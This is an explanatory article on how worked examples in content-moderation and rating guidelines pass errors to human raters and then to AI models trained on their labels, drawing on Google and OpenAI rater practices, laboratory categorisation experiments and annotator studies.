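# How worked examples in content guidelines pass errors to raters and AI models

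## What worked examples do in a content guideline

A content guideline sets out what content a company allows and how to judge a particular item. Social media companies write guidelines for moderators, search companies for the people who grade search results, and AI developers for the people who grade chatbot answers and sometimes for the models themselves. Most guidelines combine general rules with worked examples, which are sample cases shown with a verdict (acceptable, unacceptable, or a grade on a scale) and often the reason for it. Readers turn to the examples when they are unsure what a rule means, so a mistake in one example can reappear in thousands of judgments and in any AI model trained on them.

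People paid to apply a content guideline are usually called raters, though some companies call them annotators, labelers or moderators. A label is the verdict a rater records for one item.

Google's search raters are among the best documented. Google's *Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (2023), a short public overview, lists about 16,000 of them, with some 7,000 in North America, 4,000 in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, 4,000 in Asia and the Pacific and 1,000 in Latin America. Outside vendors employ them, and they must pass a test on the full manual. The manual, Google's *General Guidelines* (2025), is 182 pages long. *Explaining Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (Rijo, 2026) confirms that it was still the current edition in October 2026. Google pools the ratings to test changes to its ranking systems, and no single rating moves a web page up or down. According to Rijo, court records show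 that those systems are also trained on some of the ratings.

AI developers use the same kind of labor. Drawing on leaked documents, Cox reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (September 2026) that OpenAI has hundreds of contractors reading real ChatGPT conversations. A contractor reads the user's prompt, summarizes what the user seems to want, then rates and critiques a set of answers under written instruction guides. Anthropic told Cox that it also uses human review. According to beSpacific's *Inside the OpenAI project where freelancers train ChatGPT*, a separate OpenAI project has employed 3,000 to 4,000 freelancers, and hundreds of thousands of contractors worldwide filter, rank and help train AI answers.

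### Why a rule needs cases

Suppose a company runs a forum for musicians and writes the rule "no demeaning statements." Raters who all agree with the rule will still disagree about whether it covers remarks about an instrument, jokes, or insults that somebody quotes in order to object to them. The author can add more rules, but each will contain new words that are unclear in some cases, so sooner or later it is quicker to show an example.

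Google's manual, for example, requires raters to give the lowest grade to pages that promote hatred of a Specified Group, its term for groups such as people of one religion or nationality. A paragraph on tone then exempts comedy unless it is clearly mean-spirited, and a two-column table follows. The harmful column lists extremely offensive stereotypes of a group. The other column lists a stand-up routine that plays on stereotypes without being mean-spirited, along with the dictionary definition of a slur. Because stereotypes appear in both columns, a rater who looked only for the presence of a stereotype would misjudge the stand-up routine.

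OpenAI's reviewers work with similar contrasts. Their guide bars the chatbot from acting human, and Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026) reports examples in which "I found some information" is allowed and "as a chef, I like to..." is not. With the rule alone, a reviewer might have marked down every answer containing the word "I". The examples show that the rule applies to claims of living a human life.

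A full worked example has a case, a verdict and a reason. In one of Google's examples, the case is a web article about the praying mantis that calls the insects "praying mollies" and then "praying mollusks", and denies that poisonous snakes exist. The verdict is the lowest grade. Google says that a machine probably wrote the text with no human editing, but that the errors make the article untrustworthy however it was produced. The second point matters because Google tells raters elsewhere in the manual that the use of generative AI does not by itself decide a page's grade.

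For the musicians' forum, an entry might look like this:

> **Case:** "Accordion players are too dim to learn a real instrument."
> **Verdict:** Unacceptable.
> **Reason:** The post treats a group of people as less intelligent than others. A complaint about the sound of the accordion would be acceptable.

Readers can tell from the reason that the verdict also applies to posts about trombonists, but not to posts about trombones.

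### Three routes from one example

The accordion entry can influence an AI model through a rater. A rater who has read the entry sees a new post, "Trombonists can't count to five," and labels it unacceptable. The company uses many thousands of such labels to train a classifier, a model that labels content automatically. Engineers usually give the classifier the posts and labels but not the guideline, so the accordion entry affects it only through the labels raters chose after reading the entry.

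With chatbots, the labels often go into a reward model instead. This is a model that scores a chatbot's answers, and developers train it so that its scores predict which answers raters prefer. Raters typically compare two answers to the same prompt. The form in Lambert (2023), in *Comparison Labeling Instructions*, has a scale from 1, where the first answer is much better, to 8, where the second is. A common training method then fits the scores, written r, so that

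P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Let answer A tease the accordion and answer B tease the people who play it. If 90 raters in 100 correctly choose A and ten slip, the best-fitting gap between the scores is ln(90/10), or about 2.2 in favor of A. Now give the same raters a guideline in which the accordion entry has the wrong verdict, and suppose that 90 of them follow it. The gap is again 2.2, this time in favor of B. Scattered slips only narrow the gap. A shared error, meaning a mistake that many raters make in the same direction because they learned it from the same source, can reverse it, and the reward model ends up as firmly wrong as it would have been right. (Gold questions, items with a preset answer that companies mix into the work to check raters, offer no protection if their answers come from the same faulty entry.)

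Developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. AI Now Institute's *America Already Has an AI Underclass* lists OpenAI, Google and Anthropic among the companies that use it. How much a worked example matters depends on the task. Lambert asks raters which answer they personally find more useful, so a worked example has little influence. Google tells its raters to set aside their own opinions and follow the instructions and examples in the manual.

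A company can also skip the rater and put the guideline in a language model's prompt, followed by the post to be judged. The accordion entry is then an in-context example, which the model reads as part of the prompt, and the model does not change. A wrong verdict in the entry can affect the next post, but it is easy to remove because correcting the guideline text corrects every later prompt.

The remaining route is fine-tuning, which changes the model itself by training it further on chosen examples. Writers use the entry as a pattern for sample answers. For example, a writer imagines a user who wants a joke about accordion players, checks the guideline, and writes a reply that makes fun of the instrument. After training on enough of these replies, the model tends to answer the same way even without the guideline in its prompt. If the entry was wrong, correcting the document does not change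 the trained model, so the developer has to train it again.

One document can serve several of these purposes. OpenAI publishes a model specification, a written account of how its models should behave, and *Why ChatGPT Acts That Way*, *Why ChatGPT Acts That Way*

A news item on the first version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* describes it as guidelines for the human labelers whose ratings steer the model. OpenAI promises continuous updates in the *Model Spec* (2025). An update to a document like this takes effect at once where the text is in a prompt, after rereading where raters apply it, and only after new training where a model has learned from sample answers.

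### Five faults

The most obvious flaw in an example is a wrong verdict, but there are others. If the forum's guideline marks "Accordion players are too dim to learn a real instrument" as acceptable, a rater who trusts it will let the trombonist post through too. A careful rater may notice that the example conflicts with the rule and then have to choose between them. Google refers its raters to both instructions and examples without ranking them, and also asks raters to use their best judgment.

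An entry can also give the right verdict for the wrong reason. For example, an entry might call the accordion post unacceptable "because it contains the word 'dim'." A rater who applies that reason will accept "Accordion players have never had a thought worth hearing" and may reject a post about dim stage lights. Google's praying mantis entry is sound, but if its explanation had stopped at the remark about machine-written text, raters could reasonably have begun to mark down good pages made with AI.

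A skewed selection is harder to spot, because no single example needs correcting. A guideline might have twelve examples, all with the right verdict and a good reason, in which every unacceptable post is about accordionists and every acceptable one is about violinists. Raters may come to treat accordionists as the people the rule protects, and a classifier trained on their labels may treat the word "accordion" as a warning sign. The term "instruction bias" describes patterns in a guideline's examples that reappear in the data workers produce.

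Other examples are correct when the author adds them but become wrong later. Suppose accordionists call themselves "squeezers," and the guideline lists the post "The squeezers are on at nine" as acceptable. Then rival musicians start using the word as an insult, and nobody revises the entry. A policy change can also make an old example wrong. Google warns raters that its examples were accurate when it added them but that websites change, and its change log records removals of outdated examples in November 2023 and January 2025. The current manual still uses a pair of MySpace links to show raters how to recognize duplicate results. That example is probably harmless, since two addresses that lead to the same page are duplicates whatever the site. An outdated example does harm when the change affects the verdict or the reason for it.

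Finally, a guideline may lack the example a rater needs. An accordionist writes, "We accordionists are all a bit dim," and the guideline has nothing on people who mock themselves. Some raters will apply the closest example and reject the post, while others will follow their own sense of humor. Companies fill such gaps as they find them. Haynes (2025), in *Google Quality Raters Now Rate AI Overviews*, counted three new examples in the September 2025 manual that show raters how to grade AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in Google's search results. Google told Search Engine Land that the update was minor and left the overall guidance unchanged (*Google updates search quality raters guidelines adding AI Overview examples*). But three directly relevant examples are substantial guidance for a rater grading an AI Overview. All three have low grades, one "slightly meets" and two "fails to meet,"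 so a company that fills a gap with a few examples can introduce a skew. This is a risk, not a finding about Google's raters, who also have many high-graded examples of other kinds of result.

Frequent revision also causes problems. One OpenAI reviewer complained that the instructions keep changing and often conflict, according to Tech Times UK. This is weak evidence about worked examples because it is one worker's account and concerns instructions in general.

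### An error or a disputed policy

A verdict is wrong if it contradicts the policy the company intended. Suppose the forum's owners had decided to allow jokes about musicians' intelligence. An entry that accepts the accordion post would then accurately state a policy that many accordionists would dislike. They would be objecting to the owners' decision, and changing only the entry would make the guideline less accurate. If the owners had meant to ban such posts, the same entry would be an error.

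Outsiders seldom have direct evidence of intent. They can compare the entry with the rule and with neighboring examples, find out who approved it, and watch how the company responds to complaints. The company's response is the least reliable evidence, because a company under criticism has an obvious motive to call an unpopular policy a mistake. The leaked standards for Meta's chatbots raise this problem.

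Guideline writers add examples to settle what a rule leaves open, and on an open point there may be no earlier intention for an example to contradict. If the guideline's owners never considered self-mockery, whoever wrote the first entry about it set the policy. Calling that entry an error makes sense only if it conflicts with something the owners had already settled, such as what the rule plainly covers or an earlier decision. An error is therefore much easier to prove in an entry for "Accordion players are too dim" than in one for "We accordionists are all a bit dim."

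Raters' labels also cannot show whether a guideline states a disputed policy accurately or contains an error. Raters who apply the guideline faithfully behave the same way in both cases and agree with their colleagues equally often. If the company checked the labels, it would reject only those based on the error.

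## Laboratory studies of people who are given both a rule and examples

A rater who understood the rule perfectly could ignore the worked examples, so a flawed example would do no harm. Psychologists have tested whether people do this by giving them a rule that always works, showing them examples, and then presenting new items that look like one of the examples but get the opposite verdict under the rule. The examples in these experiments all have correct verdicts, so the results show how strongly people follow examples in general, and the effect of a wrong verdict has to be inferred from that.

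### Builders and diggers

Allen and Brooks published the best-known experiment of this kind in 1991, and *On the Normativity of Failing to Recall Valid Advice* (Noelle, 2001) describes it in detail. Participants sorted cartoon animals into "builders" and "diggers" according to how the animals made their homes. Each animal had five features, each with two possible values. The rule used three of these features and had no exceptions. In one version, an animal was a builder if it had at least two of the following: an angular body, spots and long legs.

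Participants practised on eight animals, five times each. After every answer, slides of the animal making its home showed them the correct category. The test then mixed these eight animals with eight new ones and gave no feedback. Each new animal differed from one practice animal only in whether it had spots. For half of the new animals, this did not change the category, because an animal with an angular body and long legs is a builder with or without spots. For the other half it did, because a spotted animal with an angular body and short legs is a builder, but the same animal without spots is a digger.

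Participants made errors on about 20% of the new animals whose twin belonged to the same category, and on about 45% of those whose twin belonged to the opposite category. Even correct answers took longer in the second case. Participants were still using the rule, since anyone who copied the twin's category would have been wrong about every animal in the second group, but they did not apply it consistently.

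In a doctoral thesis on the same kind of task, Allen found that the errors remained when participants put accuracy first and took much longer to answer. Third-grade children behaved much like adults. Participants usually noticed a mistake as soon as they made it, but when Allen asked what caused their mistakes, fewer than half considered the animal's likeness to an earlier one. If raters are similar, they will often not mention the worked example that misled them when a company asks why they mislabeled a post.

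### How close the likeness has to be

Regehr and Brooks repeated the experiment in 1993 with drawings in which each animal had its own version of every feature, so that one animal's long neck did not look like another's. The effect appeared only when the features formed a distinctive whole. It disappeared when the new animals had different necks and tails from their twins, even though necks and tails were not part of the rule.

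Thibaut and Gelaes, in *Exemplar Effects in the Context of a Categorization Rule*, found two problems with these designs. First, some animals had all three builder features or none of them, which made them especially easy to classify, and these animals always had a twin in the same category. Second, spots came last in the rule, so a participant who checked the features in order could stop after two checks if the animal's twin was in the same category, but needed all three if it was not. The animals with misleading twins were therefore harder to classify for reasons unrelated to memory.

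Thibaut and Gelaes corrected both problems and tested 24 students. The error rates were 10% with a misleading twin and 6% with a helpful one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They then made the twins more alike by changing the body from angular to round, or the reverse, instead of adding or removing spots. In a separate test, people who saw the drawings for 0.3 seconds picked the body-shape version as the closer match 76% of the time. With these closer twins, another 20 students made errors on 45% of the new animals with a misleading twin and 3% of the others.

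Participants could see the rule on a sheet of paper throughout. This suggests that raters can have the right rule in front of them and still go by a case that looks familiar.

A partial likeness can be enough to influence how people classify something. When Thibaut and Gelaes cut the animals into parts and scattered the parts around the screen, error rates were 32% with a misleading twin and 17% with a helpful one. Hannah and Brooks (2009), in *Featuring familiarity*, found that even a single familiar feature can have an influence. Similarly, one memorable phrase shared with a worked example might affect how raters classify a forum post.

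Wood (1998), in *On the rules-to-episodes transition in classification*, found a narrower effect. Participants relied on similarity only when a new item was so much like a practice item that they mistook it for the old one. When they recognized that an item was new, they used the rule, even after extensive practice and under time pressure. This suggests that a flawed example would mainly affect how people judge near-copies of it. That is still a problem for online content, where the same joke or image circulates in many slightly different versions.

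### Different rules, smaller effects

Hahn, Prat-Sala and Pothos (2002) raised another objection to the builder rule in *How Similarity Affects the Ease of Rule Application*. They pointed out that a rule of the form "at least two of these three features" is already about similarity, since applying it means judging how closely an animal matches an ideal builder. The rule itself may therefore have led participants to compare animals with one another.

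Hahn and colleagues used abstract shapes and a rule that required all three of these features: side pieces shaped like inverted triangles, a cross in the middle and a curl on top. Participants looked at 12 shapes that met the rule, three times each, and then judged 96 new ones. Some of the new shapes were similar to the examples and others were not. Among the shapes that met the rule, this similarity depended only on features the rule did not mention.

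Similarity to an example still mattered, though much less. The 42 participants in the analysis wrongly rejected 4.6% of the rule-following shapes that were similar to an example and 6.1% of those that were not. Their correct answers were also about 0.07 seconds faster for the similar ones. Among shapes that broke the rule, participants wrongly accepted 9.1% of the similar ones and 10.6% of the others, which is not a reliable difference. This result is evidence against the simplest explanation of how flawed examples cause errors, which is that raters accept anything that resembles an accepted case.

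Practice may explain part of the contrast with Allen and Brooks. Their participants classified each example repeatedly and learned the answer every time, while Hahn's participants only looked at the examples. Raters who read a manual once are more like Hahn's participants, and raters who train on sample cases with feedback are more like Allen and Brooks's. The rules and materials also differed, however, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of practice.

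The difficulty of the rule seems to matter too. When Hahn and colleagues gave other participants a rule with only one feature, they found no consistent effect of likeness, though they warned that a larger sample might reveal one. *Individual Differences in Exemplar-Based Interference During Instructed Category Learning* (Noelle and Cottrell, 2000) reports a similar pattern with circles that varied in size and in the angle of a line inside them. The examples did not reliably interfere with participants' use of a simple rule, but they interfered substantially when the rule had an exception, even though participants had no time pressure and had to show that they knew the rule before they began.

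People can still misapply a simple rule, however. In *Modeling Interference Effects In Instructed Category Learning*, Noelle and Cottrell (1996) took their rule from a 1989 experiment by Nosofsky, Clark and Shin that had a different outcome. By their account, participants in the 1989 experiment knew the rule and had 300 practice trials, yet put one of the circles in the wrong category more often than not. The circle closely resembled practice items from that category.

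Most content rules are closer to the complex rule because they have exceptions, such as Google's exemption for comedy in its rule on hateful pages. Among people given the complex rule, Noelle and Cottrell found more interference in those who were generally worse at following rules. *Individual differences in learning and transfer*, a 2014 paper, suggests that some people tend to memorize examples while others look for the underlying rule, and that this tendency may be fairly stable. A flawed example could therefore mislead some raters but not others, which would show up as disagreement between them.

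Telling people when they are wrong helps only partly. *Rules and Exemplars in Categorization* (Brumby and Hahn, 2007) reports a follow-up to Hahn's experiment. This time, participants saw "CORRECT!" or "WRONG!" after every answer and heard a beep with each mistake. The overall error rate was 4.9%, compared with 7.6% without feedback. But participants still made more errors on rule-following shapes that did not resemble the examples (36) than on those that did (21), and they were still slower to accept the dissimilar shapes.

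The effect of similarity to the examples is hard to explain if people simply choose whichever method works best. *Ignore Similarity If You Can* (2017) describes a computer simulation that could use either the rule or its stored examples. With feedback, the simulation learned to avoid the examples because they led to errors, and the effect of similarity shrank, but it did not shrink in the human participants. *Exemplar similarity and rule application* (Hahn, Prat-Sala and colleagues, 2010) compared four experiments and concluded that people cannot consciously control the effect.

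Allen found that participants had more control over their use of similarity. They were able to stop relying on it when nearly all the new items closely resembled misleading earlier examples. Both findings could be true if similarity automatically causes small differences in speed, but people can still overrule a familiar case when they have reason to distrust it. A rater has little reason to distrust a single wrong entry in an otherwise reliable manual.

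### A model of judgment by likeness

The exemplar model of classification describes how a person would judge new items by comparing them with remembered examples. It has two steps. The first turns the distance between the new item and each example into a similarity:

similarity = exp(−c × distance)

Distance can be as simple as the number of features on which two items differ, so the twins in Allen and Brooks's experiment are at distance 1. The constant c sets how quickly similarity falls as distance grows. The next step compares the totals:

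P(verdict) = summed similarity to examples with that verdict / summed similarity to all examples

Suppose the guideline for the musicians' forum has three examples and c = 1. A new post is at distance 1 from an example that the guideline wrongly marks acceptable, and at distances 2 and 3 from the other two, which it correctly marks unacceptable.

| Example | Distance | Similarity | Verdict in the guideline |
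|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.368 | Acceptable (wrong) |
| B | 2 | 0.135 | Unacceptable |
| C | 3 | 0.050 | Unacceptable |

The chance that the rater calls the post acceptable is 0.368 / (0.368 + 0.135 + 0.050), or about 67%. Example A, which has the wrong verdict, outweighs the two correct examples combined because it is closer to the post. If the company corrects example A, no example labeled acceptable remains and the chance falls to zero.

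A real guideline would also have some examples that really are acceptable. If there is one at distance 2, the chance of "acceptable" is 73% before the correction and 20% after it. Adding more correct examples without fixing the error works less well. With the original three examples and two more unacceptable ones at distance 2, the chance is still 45%.

The result also depends on c, which is high for a rater who relies almost entirely on the closest match. At c = 2, the wrong example has even more influence and the chance in the original case rises to 87%, while at c = 0.5 it is 51%.

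These figures are for someone who uses only the examples. A rater who applied the rule correctly to half of the posts and judged the other half by their similarity to the examples would accept this post about 33% of the time. The experiments suggest that people do use some mixture of the two. Thibaut and Gelaes list the features of the animals that Regehr and Brooks drew. For those animals, the model with c = 1 and no rule gives an average error rate of 32% with a helpful twin and 55% with a misleading one. Allen and Brooks's participants, who sorted animals built on much the same plan, made somewhat fewer errors, about 20% and 45%. The comparison is rough because other values of c would give different error rates.

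Noelle and Cottrell built a fuller version in which one part of a simulated network held the rule and another learned from the examples. It used the same exponential fall in similarity and a similar choice ratio. When they added random noise to the part that held the rule, the network made errors much like those of their participants.

### Whether it is rational to rely on examples

Relying on examples looks like a failing in these experiments partly because the experimenters supplied a perfect rule. Rules outside the laboratory are rarely perfect. Noelle notes that teachers give approximate advice, leave out exceptions and sometimes make mistakes, so a learner may have good reason to trust a similar case over the rule. Hahn and colleagues make a related argument using the rule that birds fly. The rule is true of most birds but has too many exceptions to list, and when a bird looks unlike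 any seen before, that may be a sign that the rule does not apply.

Noelle tested a specific version of this idea, using a theory of memory by the psychologist John Anderson. In this theory, a good memory retrieves whatever a person is most likely to need at that moment:

P(needed | past use, situation) = P(needed | past use) × P(situation | needed) / P(situation)

The first term on the right is high for memories used recently and often, and the rest of the formula is high for memories that fit the present situation. A practice animal scores high on both because the participant has just seen it several times and it looks like the new animal. The participant learned the rule at the start, and because the rule is a sentence, it does not resemble a drawing.

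The simulation supported the idea only after Noelle adjusted it. In the basic version, the program always followed the rule. When Noelle let it choose memories at random in proportion to their scores, it made errors on 12% of the animals with misleading twins, compared with 45% for people. Noelle then assumed that people also silently rehearse their most recent memories, and the error rate rose to 42%. Anderson had already used this assumption to explain other results, but acknowledged that it went beyond the theory of an ideal memory. The simulation shows that a sensible memory system with a habit of rehearsal could produce the effect, but it does not establish whether the habit itself is rational.

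Tenenbaum argues that following rules and comparing examples are both special cases of Bayesian learning, in which people weigh possible meanings of a concept against the evidence. On this view, a worked example is evidence of what the rule's writer meant. This seems to describe a rater who reads "no demeaning statements," is unsure what it covers, and checks the accordion entry to find out. If this habit is sensible, it will be harder to train raters out of it, and a wrong entry will mislead careful raters as well as careless ones.

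Professionals also combine rules with cases. Hahn and colleagues point out that all Western legal systems use both statutes and precedents, in proportions that differ between countries. Noelle and Cottrell cite a 1991 study of medical diagnosis by Brooks, Norman and Allen as further evidence that experience with examples can lead people away from instructions. But diagnostic rules have exceptions, and a doctor who notices a resemblance to an earlier patient may be right to act on it. In laboratory work for Allen's thesis, memory for similar items improved performance when the rule was not fully reliable.

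### From drawings to text

The original effect depended on pictures, which is the main obstacle to applying this research to written guidelines. When Allen and Brooks replaced each drawing with a written list of its features, the effect almost disappeared. Most guidelines are text, and so are many of the posts that raters judge.

Whether this is reassuring depends on why the lists made a difference. Noelle's explanation is that the lists used the same words as the rule. A participant who has learned that builders have spots will easily remember the rule when reading the word "spots". Noelle's simulation showed the same effect. Once the rule and the items shared features, its answers again followed the rule, even with rehearsal.

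Forum posts are seldom like that. "Trombonists can't count to five" shares no words with "no demeaning statements," and a rater has to interpret both before applying the rule to the post. But the post obviously resembles the entry about accordion players. If Noelle is right, the feature lists are a good guide to rules that ban particular words, and the drawings may be a better guide to rules about tone, intent or harm.

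Thibaut and Gelaes suggest instead that printed lists look too similar for any one of them to bring an earlier one to mind. If so, flawed examples would generally do less harm in guidelines for text than in guidelines for photographs, videos and memes. But real posts vary more than lists of five features, and an unusual insult may be as memorable as an unusual visual feature.

None of these experiments used posts or a guideline of realistic length, so they cannot show which of the two explanations is right for raters. Experiments with annotators who label real text come closer to doing so. The laboratory work still gives guideline writers a reason to check more than whether each example's verdict is correct. In Allen and Brooks's experiment every example was correct, yet people misjudged close to half of the new animals that looked like an example from the other category. A correct example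 in a guideline can mislead in the same way if there is no example just on the other side of the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable. In the model, adding an unacceptable example at distance 1 to the original three reduces the chance of a wrong "acceptable" from 67% to 40%, even if nobody has noticed that example A is wrong.

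## Experiments and dataset studies with annotators

Researchers who collect training data have tested examples on people paid to label or write material. This work is closer to a rater's job than sorting cartoon animals is, and a few of the tasks involve hate speech or forum moderation. The researchers varied whether the instructions had examples, which ones they had, or how often each verdict came up. None deliberately included a wrong verdict, although one experiment came close by accident.

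### Pictures of surgical instruments

In the largest of these experiments, 864 people outlined surgical instruments in 14,040 medical images (Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues, 2022, *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis*). Of them, 156 worked for four professional labeling companies and 708 were crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each person saw one of three sets of instructions: a short text, a longer text with counterexamples and uncommon cases, or the longer text with pictures.

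The longer text barely changed the number of severe errors, meaning outlines that scored zero for overlap with the correct one. They rose by a median of 0.4% across the five providers. Pictures cut severe errors by a median of 33.9% compared with the longer text, with reductions of 13.6% to 52.3% across providers. The odds of a severe error with pictures were 0.37 times the odds with the short text. An annotator who made severe errors on half of the images with the short text would make them on about 27% with pictures.

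Most of the improvement was on difficult images, such as those with poor lighting or instruments that cross. Once annotators had found an instrument, the example pictures did not make their outlines significantly more accurate. The examples seem to have helped annotators decide what to outline, which is the part of their work most like a rater's.

The pictures cut severe errors by a median of 34.4% among professional annotators and 13.6% among crowdworkers. The professionals may have gained more because they studied the pictures more closely. If so, they would also be more likely to learn a wrong verdict from a picture.

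Rädsch and colleagues also surveyed professional annotators, and the 298 whose answers they kept named poor instructions as the main cause of problems in their work. These annotators expected both longer text and pictures to help, but only the pictures did. Outsiders can rarely check such instructions for mistakes, since 76% of the recent competitions registered with the main international society for medical image analysis did not report the instructions used to label their data.

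*Quality Assured* (Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by the same group, shows that the instruction sets differed in more than pictures. It gives the length of each: 168 words on seven slides, 446 words on ten, and 961 words on sixteen. The set with pictures had more than twice as much text as the longer set without them, and it illustrated rare cases, so some of its benefit may have come from the added cases and captions. Length alone is an unlikely explanation, since going from 168 to 446 words had not improved results.

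The follow-up mainly tested quality assurance, the checking that labeling companies do before delivery. It covered 57,648 outlines by 924 annotators. At the four companies, 34 experienced workers reviewed the outlines and corrected them where they saw a need. Checking achieved little when everyone had only the short text. With either of the fuller sets of instructions, it left the median overlap score unchanged at two companies and raised it by less than 2% at the other two. Annotators whose instructions included pictures did far better without checking than annotators with the short text did with it.

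Practice might explain some of this, because the companies all worked through the three sets from the shortest to the fullest. But different annotators did each round, and the second round was no better than the first. Checking helped more with certain images, such as those where an instrument was underexposed or partly hidden.

The checkers read the same instructions as the annotators, which may be one reason they added so little. This would matter more if an example were wrong, because the checkers would learn the same wrong verdict as the annotators.

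### Examples of hard cases

Raters' instructions often leave open what the company wants, whereas most people would agree on the correct outline of a surgical instrument. Pradhan, Schaekermann and Lease (2021) studied this ambiguity in *In Search of Ambiguity*, using the question "Is there a dog in this image?" and two variants that asked about a "fake dog" and a "toy dog." Each question had two possible meanings, and workers had to infer from the examples which one the researchers intended.

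To find examples for the instructions, the researchers first asked other workers to search the web for pictures that the question left unclear. One worker submitted a photograph of a man, which looked like spam until the researchers recognized the television celebrity Dog the Bounty Hunter. They then added some of the unclear pictures to the instructions, with the intended verdicts. Other groups of workers saw randomly chosen examples or none. The table shows the percentage of images that workers labeled as the researchers intended.

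| Question and intended meaning | No examples | Random examples | Ambiguous examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog: dogs of any size | 75.6 | 83.0 | 88.0 |
| Dog: dogs, wolves and foxes | 70.1 | 66.4 | 89.5 |
| Fake dog: animals easily confused with dogs | 47.8 | 59.0 | 68.5 |
| Fake dog: cartoons, toys, robots, statues and objects | 78.7 | 85.5 | 85.8 |
| Toy dog: small breeds | 69.1 | 78.7 | 89.2 |
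| Toy dog: children's toys | 92.9 | 96.0 | 93.5 |

Random examples usually helped, and ambiguous ones usually helped more. Random examples lowered accuracy only in the task that counted wolves and foxes as dogs, from 70.1% to 66.4%. The examples may have confirmed the ordinary meaning of "dog" for these workers. The drop could also be chance, because only nine workers judged each image.

Workers applied the ambiguous examples to kinds of images the examples did not show. In the same task, the instructions showed a robot dog with the verdict "no" and had no example of a stuffed toy. Workers labeled 22% of the stuffed toys correctly with random examples and all of them correctly with the ambiguous examples, which fits the exemplar model because a stuffed dog is much like a robot dog. On other kinds of unclear images for which they had no example, workers were slightly less accurate with the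 ambiguous examples (76%) than with the random ones (82%).

Workers can also agree on a wrong answer when they lack the right example. In two of the six tasks, the majority answer from the nine workers given random examples was wrong on the ambiguous images. Individual accuracy on those images was about 42% in both tasks, compared with 99% and 87% on the clear ones. These workers started with the same assumption, which the instructions didn't correct, rather than learning the error from a faulty example.

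### A skewed mix of training answers

Correct examples in a guideline can also mislead raters if their proportions are skewed. Le, Edmonds and colleagues tested this in *Ensuring quality in crowdsourced search relevance evaluation* (2010) with workers who judged search results from an online store. The workers labeled each result as matching, not matching, off topic or spam. For the search "iphone," for example, an iPhone matches and an iPhone case does not.

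All workers read the same instructions and had to pass a training stage of 20 results, with feedback on their mistakes. Afterwards, they saw five more training items for every 20 real ones. These were gold questions, and workers who got too many wrong had to stop. The five groups differed only in their training items. The correct training answer was "not matching" for 8% of items in the first group and 84% in the last, and "matching" for 73% in the first and 13% in the last. In the real test, about 83% of results did not match. The table shows how often workers were right and how many of the non-matching results they recognized.

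| "Not matching" in training | Individual accuracy | Non-matching results recognized by individuals | Recognized by majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 69.0% | 70.4% | 86.5% |
| 23.3% | 70.8% | 71.4% | 91.7% |
| 47.3% | 74.9% | 77.4% | 91.9% |
| 56% | 76.3% | 80.0% | 86.3% |
| 84% | 79.0% | 82.8% | 92.1% |

Workers chose "not matching" more often the more often it had been the right answer in training. By a rough calculation from the published averages, the first group gave this label to about 64% of the test results and the last group to about 75%, a shift of about 11 percentage points for a very large difference in training. The training answers were all correct, and only their proportions differed between groups.

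Part of this shift may come from which workers stayed in the task. Of the 255 people who arrived, 149 did the training and 116 passed it. In the first group, a worker who always answered "matching" would have been right about 73% of the time in training, so the gold questions may have let through people who already favored that label. Some workers had probably also done earlier versions of the task, in which about 80% of results matched.

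Majority voting corrected many of the workers' errors. In the first group, individuals recognized 70.4% of the non-matching results, and voting raised this to 86.5% because workers often missed different ones. Voting would not help in the same way if workers made the same error.

The best mix of training answers depends on how accuracy is measured. Individual accuracy was highest when the training answers resembled the real results, but a worker could have scored 82.7% by answering "not matching" every time, which is better than the average worker in any group. The majority vote was most accurate in the middle group, where the two main answers were about equally common, at 87.7% compared with 85% in the group whose training resembled the real results. Le and colleagues therefore recommend training questions that do not favor any answer.

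Training with feedback influences raters more than a few examples on a page, so a skewed guideline would probably shift labels less than such training does. However, many companies do train raters on sample cases. In *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues (2021) conclude from earlier research that showing workers expert examples at the start of a task trains them effectively, but that the choice of examples can bias them.

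### Hate speech and forum moderation

Most experiments on hate speech have changed other things as well as the examples. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) had 60 annotators label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. One group of 20 gave personal opinions, another had a short definition of hate speech, and the third had detailed guidelines.

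The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for complete agreement. It was 0.20 for personal opinions, 0.15 with the short definition and 0.78 with the detailed guidelines. Raters evidently need more than a definition to apply a shared standard. But the experiment cannot separate the effect of the examples from that of the rest of the guidelines, and raters who agree may still share an error.

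In *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (2023), which deals with misogynistic tweets, participants found the examples in the instructions useful for unclear cases, and one called a set of examples "always helpful." Another said that a tweet might count as hate speech now but might not have ten years ago. If standards change this way, an old example would teach the earlier standard to workers who find examples useful.

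Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Case Law Grounding*, compared rules with cases more directly. They recruited 35 members of three Reddit forums to decide whether comments should stay up, and 60 other people to rate the toxicity of social media posts from 1 to 5. The toxicity raters were in two groups, those who had been targets of toxic posts and those who had not. A decision about a comment counted as accurate if it matched what the forum's moderators had done, and a toxicity rating counted as accurate if it matched how similar people had rated the post.

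In one condition, participants saw the existing rules and made a decision. In the other, they saw 15 similar posts with the earlier decisions but no rules. They marked the posts they considered good precedents and then gave their own verdict, which did not have to follow those precedents. Chen and Zhang also worked out the verdict the chosen precedents implied.

In four of the five groups, the implied verdicts were 16.0 to 23.3 percentage points more accurate than decisions from rules, but participants' own verdicts after reading the cases were not reliably more accurate than those decisions. The fifth group came from a forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Its members' own verdicts were 20 points more accurate than decisions from rules, but the implied verdicts were not reliably more accurate.

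In four groups, reading relevant cases did not produce a clear improvement. People may rely on their own judgment even after picking out suitable precedents. If so, they would also resist some wrong examples. But the groups were small, so a real benefit could have gone undetected.

A company that makes precedents binding would lose this protection. Chen and Zhang treat the earlier decisions as correct, so a mistaken one would carry over into the new verdict unless other precedents outvoted it. The number of similar cases therefore matters. In simulations, accuracy was unpredictable with only one or three and usually steadier with more. Many guidelines have only one or two examples on a given point.

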